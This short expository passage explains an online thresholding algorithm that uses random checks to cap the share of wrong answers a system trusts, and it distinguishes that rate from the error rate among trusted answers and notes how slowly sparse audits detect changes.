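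Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm uses random checks too. When a check finds a wrong answer, the algorithm tightens the cut-off if the system would have trusted that answer and relaxes it slightly if not. For a 10% target, the tightening step is nine times the relaxing step, so the two balance when the system trusts one in ten wrong answers. Checks on answers in the trusted range are rare, so the algorithm gives each one more weight. The guarantee of meeting the target needs no assumption about where the questions come from, but it allows some extra error that depends on the number of questions.

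This algorithm limits the share of wrong answers that the system trusts, which is different from the share of trusted answers that are wrong. Suppose the target is 10%, and the system trusts 10% of wrong answers and 50% of right ones. At 60% accuracy, 12% of the trusted answers are wrong. At 30% accuracy, 32% are wrong, although the system still meets its target. Someone who needs to limit errors among trusted answers would have to track that rate separately.

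Random checks also take time to reveal a change. If the system checks 2% of the answers it would otherwise trust, about 49 wrong answers reach users for each one a check finds.
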